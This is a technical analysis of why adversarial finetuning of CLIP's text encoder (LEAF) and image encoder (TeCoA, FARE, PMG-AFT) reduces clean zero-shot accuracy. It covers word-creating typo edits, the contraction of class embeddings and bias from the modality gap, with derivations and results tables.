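Giving "7itten" the average of the "kitten" and "mitten" embeddings does not move the embedding of either correct caption. Those embeddings move only if an edit turns one caption into the other, as when "kitten" becomes "mitten".

Let $p$ and $q$ be the original embeddings of two captions that are one edit apart. Suppose that each caption's output puts weight $a$ on the other caption's target and $1-a$ on its own. The best outputs are then

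$$z_p=(1-a)\,p+a\,q,\qquad z_q=(1-a)\,q+a\,p$$

and the distance between them is

$$\|z_p-z_q\|=|1-2a|\,\|p-q\|$$

If the captions start 10 units apart and $a$ is 0.2, each moves 2 units towards the other, so they end up 6 units apart, or 60% of the original distance. At $a=0.5$ they coincide. At $a=0.8$ they are again 6 units apart, but they have passed each other, and each is now closer to the other's original position than to its own.

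The same calculation works for $K$ classes if each class spreads the weight $a$ evenly over the targets of all the others. Every pairwise distance, and therefore the mean, is then multiplied by $|1-aK/(K-1)|$, which is about 0.78 for ten classes and $a=0.2$.

The value of $a$ is hard to estimate. Without the semantic constraint, which rejects edits that create new English words, LEAF almost never trains on an unaltered caption. A caption therefore stays near its own target mostly because of the encoder's starting point and training on misspellings such as "kittxn", which the encoder embeds much like the correct word.

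### Why a stronger search should make this worse

Random typos rarely produce another word. The prompt "a photo of a bear" has 35 slots, so an alphabet of 100 characters allows 3,500 single-character changes. Only about twenty of them turn "bear" into another English word, such as "beer", "pear" or "beard". With $\rho=1$, the chance of picking one of these changes is roughly 0.6%.

A larger search easily finds substitutions that make another word. Suppose the first stage of the attack has selected the "b" in "bear" for replacement. Eleven letters in that slot make another word, from "dear" to "year". A single random character has an 11% chance of being one of them, while 5 draws have a 44% chance of including at least one and 50 draws have a 99.7% chance. The attack then keeps the candidate that moves the embedding most, which will often be one that makes a new word, since CLIP's pretraining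 pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart.

The unconstrained attacks shown by Abad Rocamora and colleagues fit this account. They include changes like "bear" to "beer", and one attack turned "Three teddy bears" into "Tree teddy beans". Seven of the ten edits in their five examples produce a different English word. But they chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the share across all edits could be much lower.

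Before training, the worst single edits moved ViT-L/14's embeddings of news texts by a squared distance of 82.6, compared with 58.4 when the attack had to follow the semantic constraint. The constraint therefore forbids many of the most damaging edits, although it also forbids some edits that don't create a word.

Similarly, robust training can make an image model ignore changes that matter, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If the permitted alterations are large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model that resists all of them will call the 5 a 3. They tested a digit classifier that provably kept 87% accuracy on the original labels under any alteration within a set limit. When they altered digits by hand within that limit so that people read them differently, the classifier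 agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time.

A smaller limit can avoid this for images but not for text, because a single character edit is the smallest possible change and can already turn "bear" into "beer". The attack therefore has to exclude particular edits, which it does with the semantic constraint.

### Accuracy with the semantic constraint

If edits that create words cause much of the damage, excluding them should restore clean accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated all twelve training runs with the constraint. The brackets show the difference in points from the matching run without it:

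| $k$ | $\rho$ | ImageNet, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74.7 (0.0) | 54.4 (−3.2) |
| 1 | 2 | 74.8 (+0.3) | 56.9 (−3.8) |
| 1 | 5 | 74.8 (+2.8) | 58.6 (−4.3) |
| 1 | 10 | 74.8 (+4.7) | 59.9 (−4.9) |
| 1 | 20 | 73.6 (+6.1) | 60.7 (−4.5) |
| 1 | 50 | 72.6 (+7.1) | 63.2 (−3.1) |
| 2 | 1 | 74.7 (+1.2) | 55.8 (−4.4) |
| 2 | 2 | 75.5 (+2.2) | 58.6 (−4.7) |
| 2 | 5 | 75.2 (+7.8) | 59.9 (−5.5) |
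| 2 | 10 | 74.1 (+13.7) | 61.5 (−5.5) |
| 2 | 20 | 73.0 (+17.7) | 62.8 (−3.9) |
| 2 | 50 | 70.5 (+17.2) | 63.5 (−4.3) |

With two edits and $\rho=50$, the constraint recovered 17.2 of the 21.4 points of accuracy that the unconstrained run had lost, but lowered text robustness by 4.3 points. It also made larger searches much less harmful. With one edit, clean accuracy stayed at or slightly above the baseline's 74.7% up to $\rho=10$, where the unconstrained run had lost 4.6 points.

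Another possible explanation for these results is that the constraint simply weakens the attack. It rejects many candidate edits, and when it rejects all of them, the encoder trains on the unedited caption. Weaker attacks do less damage whatever kind of edit they make. Training on unedited captions also keeps their embeddings close to the original ones, which corresponds to a smaller $a$ in the derivation.

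One way to compare the two explanations is to look at runs that ended up equally robust. Five runs scored between 62.8% and 63.5% on attacked news texts:

| Constraint | $k$ | $\rho$ | AG-News, attacked | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 5 | 62.9 | 72.0 |
| No | 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Yes | 2 | 20 | 62.8 | 73.0 |
| Yes | 1 | 50 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Yes | 2 | 50 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

The constrained runs show no advantage here, and no clear advantage around 60% robustness, where two unconstrained runs scored 73.5% and 74.5% on ImageNet and four constrained runs scored between 73.6% and 75.2%. On this evidence, a milder unconstrained attack does about as well as a strong constrained one, so weakening the attack could alone account for the recovered accuracy.

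The comparison has two limits, however. First, every unconstrained run that lost more than 3 points on ImageNet exceeded 64% robustness, but no constrained run exceeded 63.5%, so the runs with the largest losses have no constrained run of equal robustness to compare with. Second, the robustness test let the attacker create new words, which favours encoders trained on such edits. The constrained runs might have done better than the unconstrained ones if the test had excluded these edits.

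A control experiment could separate the explanations by training with an unconstrained attack that discards candidates at random, as often as the constraint rejects them. If clean accuracy recovered as much as it does with the constraint, the weaker attack would explain the recovery, but if accuracy stayed low, the new words would be the reason.

### How the effect could reach unrelated classes

Edits that create words cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. With $\rho=50$, the constrained runs still lost 2.1 points with one edit and 4.2 with two. Some new words, such as "grads", got past the constraint. But the constraint also allows misspellings that are not words, and two names can share one of these. For example, "kitten" and "mitten" are both one edit away from "7itten".

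*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) builds a defence against typos around the misspellings that different words share. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so no system can always tell which word the writer meant. The defence sorts words into groups and replaces every word with the most common member of its group. The most cautious version puts any two words that share a typo in the same group. This also joins words that share none. "At" and "about" end up together because "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot".

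Jones and colleagues estimate how much a group lowers accuracy by representing it as an average of its words, weighted by how common each word is. This is the same formula as for the best output above. They also found that merging lowers accuracy on correctly spelt text. Across six language tasks, BERT averaged 86.2% without the defence and 72.7% with the most cautious grouping. A version with smaller groups reached 76.1% and was also slightly more accurate under attack (71.3% compared with 70.0%).

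Shared misspellings can't directly explain why the ten ImageNet classes moved closer together. A few ImageNet names are one edit apart, such as "quill" and "quilt", but most are many edits apart, like "goldfish" and "toaster". If averaging is the cause, most of the contraction must have spread through the weights that all texts share. This is a conjecture that the LEAF paper doesn't test.

Adversarial finetuning could pull class embeddings together in at least two ways. CLIP's text encoder splits a text into words and word fragments, as Tran and Rossetto describe, and looks up a learned vector for each. When an attack turns "bear" into "beer", training can change how the encoder processes "beer" wherever it appears, including in the prompt for ImageNet's "beer bottle" class. The encoder could also learn to react less to any single word, since any word might be a typo. This would especially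 affect class prompts, because prompts such as "a photo of a goldfish" and "a photo of a toaster" differ in only one word. An encoder that reacts less to that word places the two prompts closer together.

The loss measurements partly support the second possibility. For the main ViT-L/14 model, which was trained with the constraint, the loss against constrained attacks fell from 58.4 to 23.6. The loss against unconstrained attacks also halved, and those attacks probably included some edits that create words. If changing "bear" to "beer" now moves the embedding less than before, the two words have become harder to tell apart.

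The larger models fit this pattern less well. The unconstrained loss fell by about 31% for both ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, but only ViT-g/14 lost clean accuracy on ImageNet, so a weaker response to edits doesn't seem to determine how much accuracy a model loses.

Earlier work on language models found that training a model to ignore harmless word changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training they randomly replaced words with close neighbours, which were meant to be synonyms. This cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11%. But when they replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change the answer, BERT wrongly kept its old answer in 63% of attacks, up from 56%, and RoBERTa in 67%,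 also up from 56%.

The models had thus become less responsive to changes in meaning, although most of the training edits were supposed to preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues reversed this by adding a loss term that pushes a sentence's embedding away from that of a version with one word replaced by its opposite. BERT's failure rate on opposites fell to about 34%, but synonym attacks then succeeded 26% of the time. Their models were classifiers trained with labels, so the result shows only that a CLIP text encoder might behave the same way.

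### Effects on ordinary captions

The main LEAF model changed the embeddings of ordinary text much less than those of misspelt text. For ViT-L/14, the embeddings of unedited news texts moved an unsquared distance of about 2.6, while the worst edits had moved the original encoder's embeddings by about 9.1. Two texts that each move by 2.6 can come at most 5.2 closer together, and only if they move straight towards each other. There is no such figure for the unconstrained runs, where accuracy fell most.

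Searching for images by caption also got only slightly worse for ViT-L/14, which lost 0.4 points. A small loss is consistent with the text encoder reacting slightly less to each word, because a caption's other words can make up for a weaker response to one of them. The larger models lost more, 1.8 points for ViT-H/14 and 4.7 for ViT-g/14. Both encoders changed in this test, so the image encoders may have caused part of those losses.

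Another experiment in the LEAF paper is evidence against a broad loss of information about words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their embeddings, starting with random text and adjusting it to match each caption's embedding. They recovered 34.4% of the words with the original ViT-L/14 and 46.4% with the LEAF encoder. The search may be easier with a robust encoder, so the LEAF embeddings don't necessarily contain more information, but they still distinguish many individual words.

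Tran and Rossetto's tests of the LEAF ViT-H/14 model give similar evidence. Its image rankings changed considerably when they replaced words with synonyms, which would be surprising if the encoder had stopped reacting to individual words. Their brittleness measure for each model includes the average cosine distance between all pairs of their 190 unaltered queries, but they don't report that average separately. The averages for ViT-H/14 with and without LEAF would show directly whether the training had drawn ordinary queries closer together.

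## When smaller distances between classes cause errors

A text encoder that is less sensitive to each word places class prompts closer together. This causes a new error only if an image becomes more similar to a wrong class than to the right one. The distance between two classes limits how much an image's similarities to them can differ. Within that limit, errors depend on how each class moves relative to the images.

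### The limit that distance sets

Scale an image embedding $x$ and two class embeddings $t_c$ and $t_{c'}$ to length 1, so that cosine similarity becomes a dot product. The gap between the image's similarities to the two classes is

$$x\cdot t_c-x\cdot t_{c'}=x\cdot(t_c-t_{c'})=\|t_c-t_{c'}\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image embedding and the difference of the two class embeddings. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed the distance between the classes. For vectors of length 1, that distance follows from their cosine similarity:

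$$\|t_c-t_{c'}\|_2=\sqrt{2-2\,t_c\cdot t_{c'}}$$

Two classes with a similarity of 0.75 are therefore about 0.71 apart, and two with a similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart.

CLIP's class embeddings are close together even before adversarial finetuning. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) compared prompts for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as "airplane" and "cat", with the names of the ImageNet classes, most of which are unrelated to them. The average similarities peaked at around 0.75, while the similarities between CIFAR-10 images and their own class prompts peaked at only about 0.25, or a distance of 1.22. A prompt about an airplane is therefore much closer to a prompt about almost anything else than to a picture of an airplane.

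The margins are small too. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a median margin of 0.005 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The average similarity was 0.26 between images and their correct classes, and 0.20 across all image-class pairs.

The limit itself therefore almost never causes an error. The distance between classes that are 0.71 apart would have to shrink by a factor of about 140 to reach 0.005. Long before that, a small change in $\theta$ can reverse the order of the two similarities.

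Ren and colleagues also showed that accuracy can fall sharply while the 45 distances between CIFAR-10's ten classes stay the same. They searched a large vocabulary for three extra class names that would lower accuracy the most. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) lowered it by 52.7 points.

### Shrinkage that keeps the ranking

The simplest harmless way to reduce distances is to shorten all the vectors by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

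Shorter vectors could explain part of the fall in distance that Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured between ten classes, if they compared embeddings without scaling them to length 1. Their training loss certainly uses unscaled embeddings, because it reached 82.6 and the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 cannot exceed 4. Averaging, the suspected cause of the contraction, also shortens vectors. For example, the average of two embeddings of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.75 has a length of 9.35.

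A second kind of shrinkage moves all the classes towards their mean $\bar t$ by the same factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

$$t'_c=\bar t+\lambda\,(t_c-\bar t)$$

The mean cancels when one class is subtracted from another, so

$$x\cdot(t'_c-t'_{c'})=\lambda\,x\cdot(t_c-t_{c'})$$

Every distance and every gap shrinks by the same factor, so positive gaps stay positive and the ranking of the classes by dot product does not change for any image.

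The even averaging derived in the previous section produces this movement, with a $\lambda$ of about 0.78 in the ten-class example, so it would pull classes together without changing their ranking by dot product.

Halving all the gaps for the husky photograph from the first section would leave "dog" as the answer but lower its probability from 88% to 72%.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, found a related pattern among 80 prompt templates. For each dataset, they selected the templates whose accuracy was within 3% of the best, then measured the average distance of the class embeddings from their mean. Templates with more widely spread classes had lower calibration error, meaning the model's stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy better. The correlation between spread and calibration error averaged −0.70 for one CLIP model and −0.76 for another. *Prompting without Panic*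 (2025) reports the same tendency on two datasets, but relies on two-dimensional plots to assess spread. Because Yoon and colleagues chose templates of similar accuracy, their result cannot show how spread and accuracy are related in general, but it does show that spread can vary, and be linked to calibration, while accuracy hardly changes.

### Why scaling back to length 1 can change the answer

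CLIP ranks classes by cosine similarity, so it divides each dot product by the length of the class embedding. Moving towards the mean shortens some embeddings more than others. If the original embeddings have length 1, the new squared length is

$$\|t'_c\|^2=(1-\lambda)^2\|\bar t\|^2+2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,t_c\cdot\bar t+\lambda^2$$

Only $t_c\cdot\bar t$ differs between classes, so a class that points in nearly the same direction as the mean keeps more of its length than an outlying class. If the dot products are positive, dividing by the length then lowers the central class's similarity relative to the outlying class's. This effect needs at least three classes, because with two the lengths are always equal.

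A small difference in length can change which class is predicted. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.78, the squared length of the mean is 0.75, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to each of two classes and 0.20 to the mean. If $t_c\cdot\bar t$ is 0.80 for one class and 0.70 for the other, the outlying class, with 0.70, scores about 0.005 higher. This gap is as large as the median margin that Ren and colleagues found.

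An invented two-dimensional example illustrates the different cases. The class embeddings are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "wolf" and (0, 1) for "cat". The image, a photograph of a wolf, has the embedding (12/13, 5/13), or about (0.92, 0.38).

| Change to the class embeddings | Mean distance | dog | wolf | cat | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.385 | wolf | 0.046 |
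| All become half as long | 0.49 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.385 | wolf | 0.046 |
| All move halfway to their mean, ranked by dot product | 0.49 | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.572 | wolf | 0.023 |
| All move halfway to their mean, scaled back to length 1 | 0.57 | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.695 | dog | −0.038 |
| Only "cat" moves, to (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.862 | wolf | 0.046 |
| Only "dog" moves, to (0.96, 0.28) | 0.82 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 0.385 | dog | −0.025 |

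When all three classes move halfway to their mean, "wolf" is the most central and keeps a length of 0.90, while "dog" shrinks to 0.84. The photograph still has its largest dot product with "wolf", but dividing by these lengths changes the prediction to "dog".

The mean distance between classes poorly predicts whether this photograph is classified correctly. Moving only "cat" lowers the mean by 38% and leaves the answer correct, while moving only "dog" lowers it by just 17% and makes the answer wrong. Moving "cat" can still cause errors on other images, since some wolf photographs on the other side of "wolf" would now be classified as cats. The errors depend on which classes move and where the images lie.

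### Uneven shifts

Suppose that finetuning changes an image's similarity to its correct class $y$ by $\delta_y$ and to a wrong class $c$ by $\delta_c$. As Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, point out, the wrong class overtakes the correct one when

$$\delta_c-\delta_y>\text{the original gap between them}$$

If only the text encoder changes, and the two class embeddings move by $v_y$ and $v_c$ but still have length 1, the left side equals $x\cdot(v_c-v_y)$. Any movement that both classes share cancels out. The difference between their movements can change the gap by at most the length of that difference, so for an image with a gap of 0.005, the two classes are certain to stay in order only if the difference is shorter than 0.005.

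Most movements do less damage than this worst case. In the 768 dimensions of ViT-L/14, a random direction has a typical component of only about 0.036 along any given image embedding. If the difference between two classes' movements is random, it would have to be about 0.14 long to change a gap by 0.005, which is about a fifth of the distance between two classes with a similarity of 0.75. Much smaller movements are enough if training moves classes systematically towards or away from the images.

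Sato and colleagues studied a systematic shift of this kind. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. One way to reduce it is to compute the vector $g$ from the average text embedding to the average image embedding, then move all texts by $\alpha g$ and all images by $-\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Before the vectors are scaled to length 1, this adds $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ to the score of class $c$. This amount differs between classes but not between images, so the correction favours the same classes for every image.

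They tested the correction on ten image datasets with ViT-B/32. At the correction strength that gave the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct answers became wrong and 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, 67% of the new errors in each dataset went to five classes, though two of the datasets have only ten classes. At $\alpha=0.5$, the classes that the formula favours also tended to receive more errors, with an average rank correlation of 0.78. Subtracting the predicted bias from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy on most datasets, which is good evidence that the bias caused some of the errors.

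At the same strength, the similarities between class embeddings had a correlation of 0.994 with the original similarities. Classes can therefore keep almost the same arrangement while predictions get much worse. The high correlation does not rule out a uniform contraction, because changes that raise all similarities together don't affect it.

The correction doesn't model LEAF's effect, because it also moves the image embeddings, while LEAF trains only the text encoder. But the comparison suggests checking whether LEAF moves some class embeddings along the direction that all image embeddings share. A class embedding that moves this way becomes more similar to nearly every photograph. If only a few classes did so, they would attract errors from all over ImageNet, whatever their distances from the other classes.

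### Separation and offset

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*, split the average gap into a part that depends only on the texts and a part that depends on the images too. Let $\bar x_c$ be the average embedding of the images of class $c$, each scaled to length 1, and let $e_c=\bar x_c-t_c$ be its offset from the class embedding. Then the average gap between $c$ and a rival $c'$, over the images of class $c$, is

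$$\bar x_c\cdot(t_c-t_{c'})=\underbrace{1-t_c\cdot t_{c'}}_{\text{text separation}}+\underbrace{e_c\cdot(t_c-t_{c'})}_{\text{effect of the offset}}$$

Text separation is half the squared distance between the two classes' text embeddings. The offset term is negative when the image embeddings lie on the rival class's side of their own class's text embedding.

In CLIP, the offset term cancels most of the text separation. When two classes have a similarity of 0.75, their text separation is 0.25. The averages from Ren and colleagues, 0.26 for the correct class and 0.20 overall, suggest a typical gap of about 0.06, which would make the offset term about −0.19. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different models and datasets, but it shows why a change in text separation cannot be read directly as a change in margin.

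The two terms also change together. In the example above, the wolf photograph can stand for the average wolf image. Its gap to "dog" is 0.046, the sum of a text separation of 0.200 and an offset term of −0.154. When "dog" moves closer, the separation falls by 0.136, to 0.064. The offset term rises to −0.089 because the direction from "dog" to "wolf" changes, even though neither the photograph nor the "wolf" embedding has moved. The gap therefore falls by 0.071, about half as much as the separation.

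Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap from the same formula, using the fact that the offset term is at least minus the length of $e_c$ times the distance between the classes. If the images of a class have an average similarity of 0.25 to their own class embedding, as they might in CLIP, $e_c$ must be at least 0.75 long. At a distance of 0.71 between the classes, the bound is then −0.28 or lower, so it doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Most of the offset is probably the modality gap, which does little harm as long as it affects all classes alike.

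One of their measurements needs careful interpretation for the same reason. On Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, they added distinguishing attributes to the prompts of easily confused classes. The average similarity between those classes fell from 0.848 to 0.739, and their "local margin" rose from 0.163 to 0.261. The new margin is exactly one minus the new similarity, so it probably measures the separation between text embeddings rather than a margin on photographs. On photographs from the same dataset, the average difference between the highest and second-highest similarity was only 0.018 with ordinary prompts.

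A separate experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much the position of the class embeddings affects accuracy. Replacing each flower's text embedding with the average embedding of two labelled photographs of that flower raised accuracy from 60.6% to 77.1% before any training. The average difference between the two highest similarities also rose, from 0.018 to 0.028.

Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, found a similar improvement with ViT-L/14 on 12 datasets. A zero-shot prediction depends only on the part of the image embedding that lies in the span of the class embeddings (the set of all their weighted sums). Zeng removed everything outside this span, then replaced the text embeddings with averaged embeddings of training images, which was clearly more accurate than ordinary zero-shot CLIP. The span therefore contained enough information to tell the classes apart, but the text embeddings were poorly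 placed within it.

Moving the classes towards their mean leaves their span unchanged unless they merge completely. If LEAF's losses come only from badly placed class embeddings, image averages restricted to LEAF's span should classify about as well as those restricted to the original span. Lower accuracy would mean that the finetuned class embeddings no longer cover some directions that matter for classification. This test would not work on ImageNet, whose 1,000 class embeddings span the whole space.

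The distance between classes also affects how easily an image attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues prove that an attack cannot reverse the order of two classes if it moves the image embedding by less than the gap divided by the distance between the classes. If the gap and distance shrink by the same factor, this limit stays the same. The one-edit LEAF runs fit this pattern, since the share of correct answers that stayed correct under an image attack hardly changed with search size. Uneven movements that balanced out could give the same result.

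### Better measurements than a mean over pairs

Across models, the average spread of class embeddings is only weakly tied to accuracy. Ren and colleagues measured this spread in several CLIP-like models on CIFAR-100. Converted to a single typical distance, their figures give about 0.69 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 1.22 for DeCLIP, a variant with additional training objectives. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, 78.0% and 78.7%, when choosing among five related classes at a time. Another variant, SLIP, also had a far wider spread than a CLIP model of the same size, but SLIP scored 63.9% and the CLIP model scored 79.7%. SLIP had less training data, which may explain its lower accuracy, but its wider spread did not make up for the difference.

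For LEAF, the first improvement would be to measure cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) instead of L2 distance between unscaled embeddings. This would remove the effect of shorter vectors and require only the class prompts.

The distance from each class to its nearest neighbour would be more informative than the mean distance, since fine differences contribute little to an average over all pairs. Zeng removed the directions in which the class embeddings vary least, up to 5% of the total variance. This reduces the typical distance between classes by at most about 2.5%, but it lowered the accuracy of the classifier built from image averages on every dataset except ImageNet.

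Neither distance includes the images, so testing directly for harm requires measuring margins on real photographs. The share of images with margins close to zero would be more useful than the average margin, because a small shift can push those images into another class. When Liu and colleagues trained CLIP on labels it had predicted itself, they sorted images into five groups by the initial difference between the two highest similarities. During training, images in the lowest group changed their predicted class an average of 13.1 times, compared with 4.3 times for those in the highest group.

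A related check is to rank the classes by their similarity to each image and see whether finetuning changed the order. If LEAF had only contracted the classes evenly, the order would change little, and the changes would favour outlying classes. The check has to use similarities between images and classes, because similarities among the classes alone would not have revealed the failure that Sato and colleagues found.

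The LEAF encoder's errors could show whether smaller distances between classes cause them. For every image that the original encoder classifies correctly and the LEAF encoder does not, one can record the correct class and the class that the LEAF encoder predicted. If contraction causes the errors, they should be most common between the pairs of classes that moved closest together. Similar classes are easy to confuse anyway, so the comparison should be between pairs that started equally close but moved by different amounts. If the errors are instead concentrated in a few classes, whatever their distance, that would suggest the kind of bias that Sato and colleagues describe.

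An experimenter could also change the distances without any training, by moving the original CLIP's class embeddings towards their mean until their average cosine distance matches that of a LEAF encoder, scaling them back to length 1 and measuring accuracy on ImageNet. If this lowered accuracy by only one or two points, uniform shrinkage could not explain most of the 21.4 points that the worst LEAF encoder lost, and uneven movements of the embeddings would have to account for the rest.

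## Accuracy losses that come from the image encoder

CLIP can lose clean accuracy even when its class embeddings don't move. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, three of the main methods for making CLIP robust to altered images, train only the image encoder, so the distances between class embeddings stay the same. Yet these methods have lowered average clean accuracy on datasets outside the training data by as much as 19 percentage points.

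### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) dates from 2022 and trains the image encoder to classify attacked images correctly. For an image $x$ of class $y$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,x,y)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(z)}},\qquad s_k(z)=\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attack searches for the altered image $z$ that minimizes this probability, and training then changes $\phi$ to raise it. FARE instead pulls the embedding of the attacked image towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, without using classes.

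In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with both methods and tested the models on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack in the last two columns had a limit of 2/255.

| Method | Training limit | ImageNet, clean | Other 13, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other 13, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
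| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 43.6 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 42.3 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 45.9 |

With the smaller perturbation limit, TeCoA raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3 points, although it trained on attacked images. It lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets by 13.1 points. FARE had almost the same robustness on those datasets and lost less than half as much clean accuracy.

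Accuracy also falls in a system that doesn't use class embeddings. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA scored 74.5% with the original image encoder, 71.7% with one trained with FARE at 2/255, and 66.9% with one trained with TeCoA at 2/255. Part of this loss may come from a mismatch between the new encoder and the rest of LLaVA, which Schlarmann and colleagues didn't retrain.

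### PMG-AFT

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tried to limit TeCoA's damage by comparing the model with the original CLIP during training. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{Org}}(z)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

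Here $p(z)$ and $p(x)$ are the class probabilities that the model being trained gives for the attacked image and the clean image, respectively, and $p_{\text{Org}}(z)$ is the original CLIP's class probabilities for the attacked image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Attacks made against the original CLIP fool it easily, but during finetuning the attacks are made against the model being trained. As that model changes, these attacks probably fool the original CLIP less often, so its outputs on the attacked images become better targets to copy.

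Wang and colleagues finetuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 1/255. They then averaged accuracy over TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.98% | 17.38% |
| Finetuning on unaltered images | 54.76% | 13.79% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| TeCoA with the $\alpha$ term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
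| PMG-AFT (both terms) | 55.71% | 31.95% |

The $\alpha$ term recovered 11.3 of the 13.0 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost, and robust accuracy rose slightly. Most of TeCoA's drop was therefore avoidable without changing the text encoder. The $\beta$ term made the model more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

The robust accuracies are for ten-step projected gradient descent, a fairly weak attack. Against AutoAttack, the original CLIP had 1.74% accuracy, TeCoA 10.33% and PMG-AFT 17.91%.

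### How much each encoder costs on ImageNet

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined original encoders with FARE image encoders and LEAF text encoders, so their results allow a comparison of the two sources of loss in the same model. The table adds two larger models to the ViT-L/14 figures from the first section. It shows clean accuracy on ImageNet, with changes from the original in brackets:

| Model | Both original | Robust image encoder | Robust text encoder | Both robust |
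|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4 | 74.7 (−1.7) | 73.4 (−3.0) | 72.6 (−3.8) |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2 | 76.8 (−0.4) | 77.0 (−0.2) | 76.8 (−0.4) |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8 | 73.8 (−4.0) | 76.3 (−1.5) | 72.0 (−5.8) |

The losses from the two encoders don't sum exactly to the total loss. In ViT-L/14, replacing the text encoder with a robust one lowers accuracy by 3.0 points if the image encoder is the original and by 2.1 if it is already robust. One way to divide the total is to average these two figures and do the same for the image encoder. This way, the text encoder accounts for about 2.6 of the 3.8 points lost in ViT-L/14, or about two thirds. In ViT-g/14, the image encoder accounts for about 4.2 of the 5.8 points. The losses in ViT-H/14 are too small to divide.

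Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that ViT-g/14 did worse because they trained its image encoder in batches of 64 images instead of 128. Since they used 10,000 steps for both larger models, the ViT-g/14 encoder also saw half as many images as the ViT-H/14 encoder. This could explain the difference between these two models, but not why ViT-L/14, whose image encoder had the longest training, lost more accuracy than ViT-H/14. The models differ in origin as well as size and training length, since the original ViT-L/14 comes from OpenAI and the other two come from OpenCLIP, a separate project.

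### Larger losses outside ImageNet

ImageNet is an easy test for these image encoders because FARE trained them on ImageNet photographs. When both the image and text encoders were robust, ViT-H/14 lost 0.4 points on ImageNet, but its average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell 7.0 points, from 77.9% to 70.9%. The same average fell from 71.6% to 66.3% for ViT-L/14 and from 76.9% to 69.0% for ViT-g/14.

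About half of the total loss for ViT-L/14 comes from one dataset, EuroSAT, which has satellite images in ten land-use classes. Accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 63.4% to 28.7%. Without it, the average loss would be about 2.9 points instead of 5.3.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report these 13 results only for models with both encoders robust. Their ViT-L/14 image encoder, however, is the FARE model that Schlarmann and colleagues had already tested on the same datasets with the original text encoder. Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of what the text encoder adds:

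| Dataset | Only the image encoder robust | Both encoders robust |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 → 25.4 | 63.4 → 28.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 → 50.0 | 55.7 → 44.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 → 70.5 | 77.5 → 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 → 89.5 | 95.2 → 92.2 |
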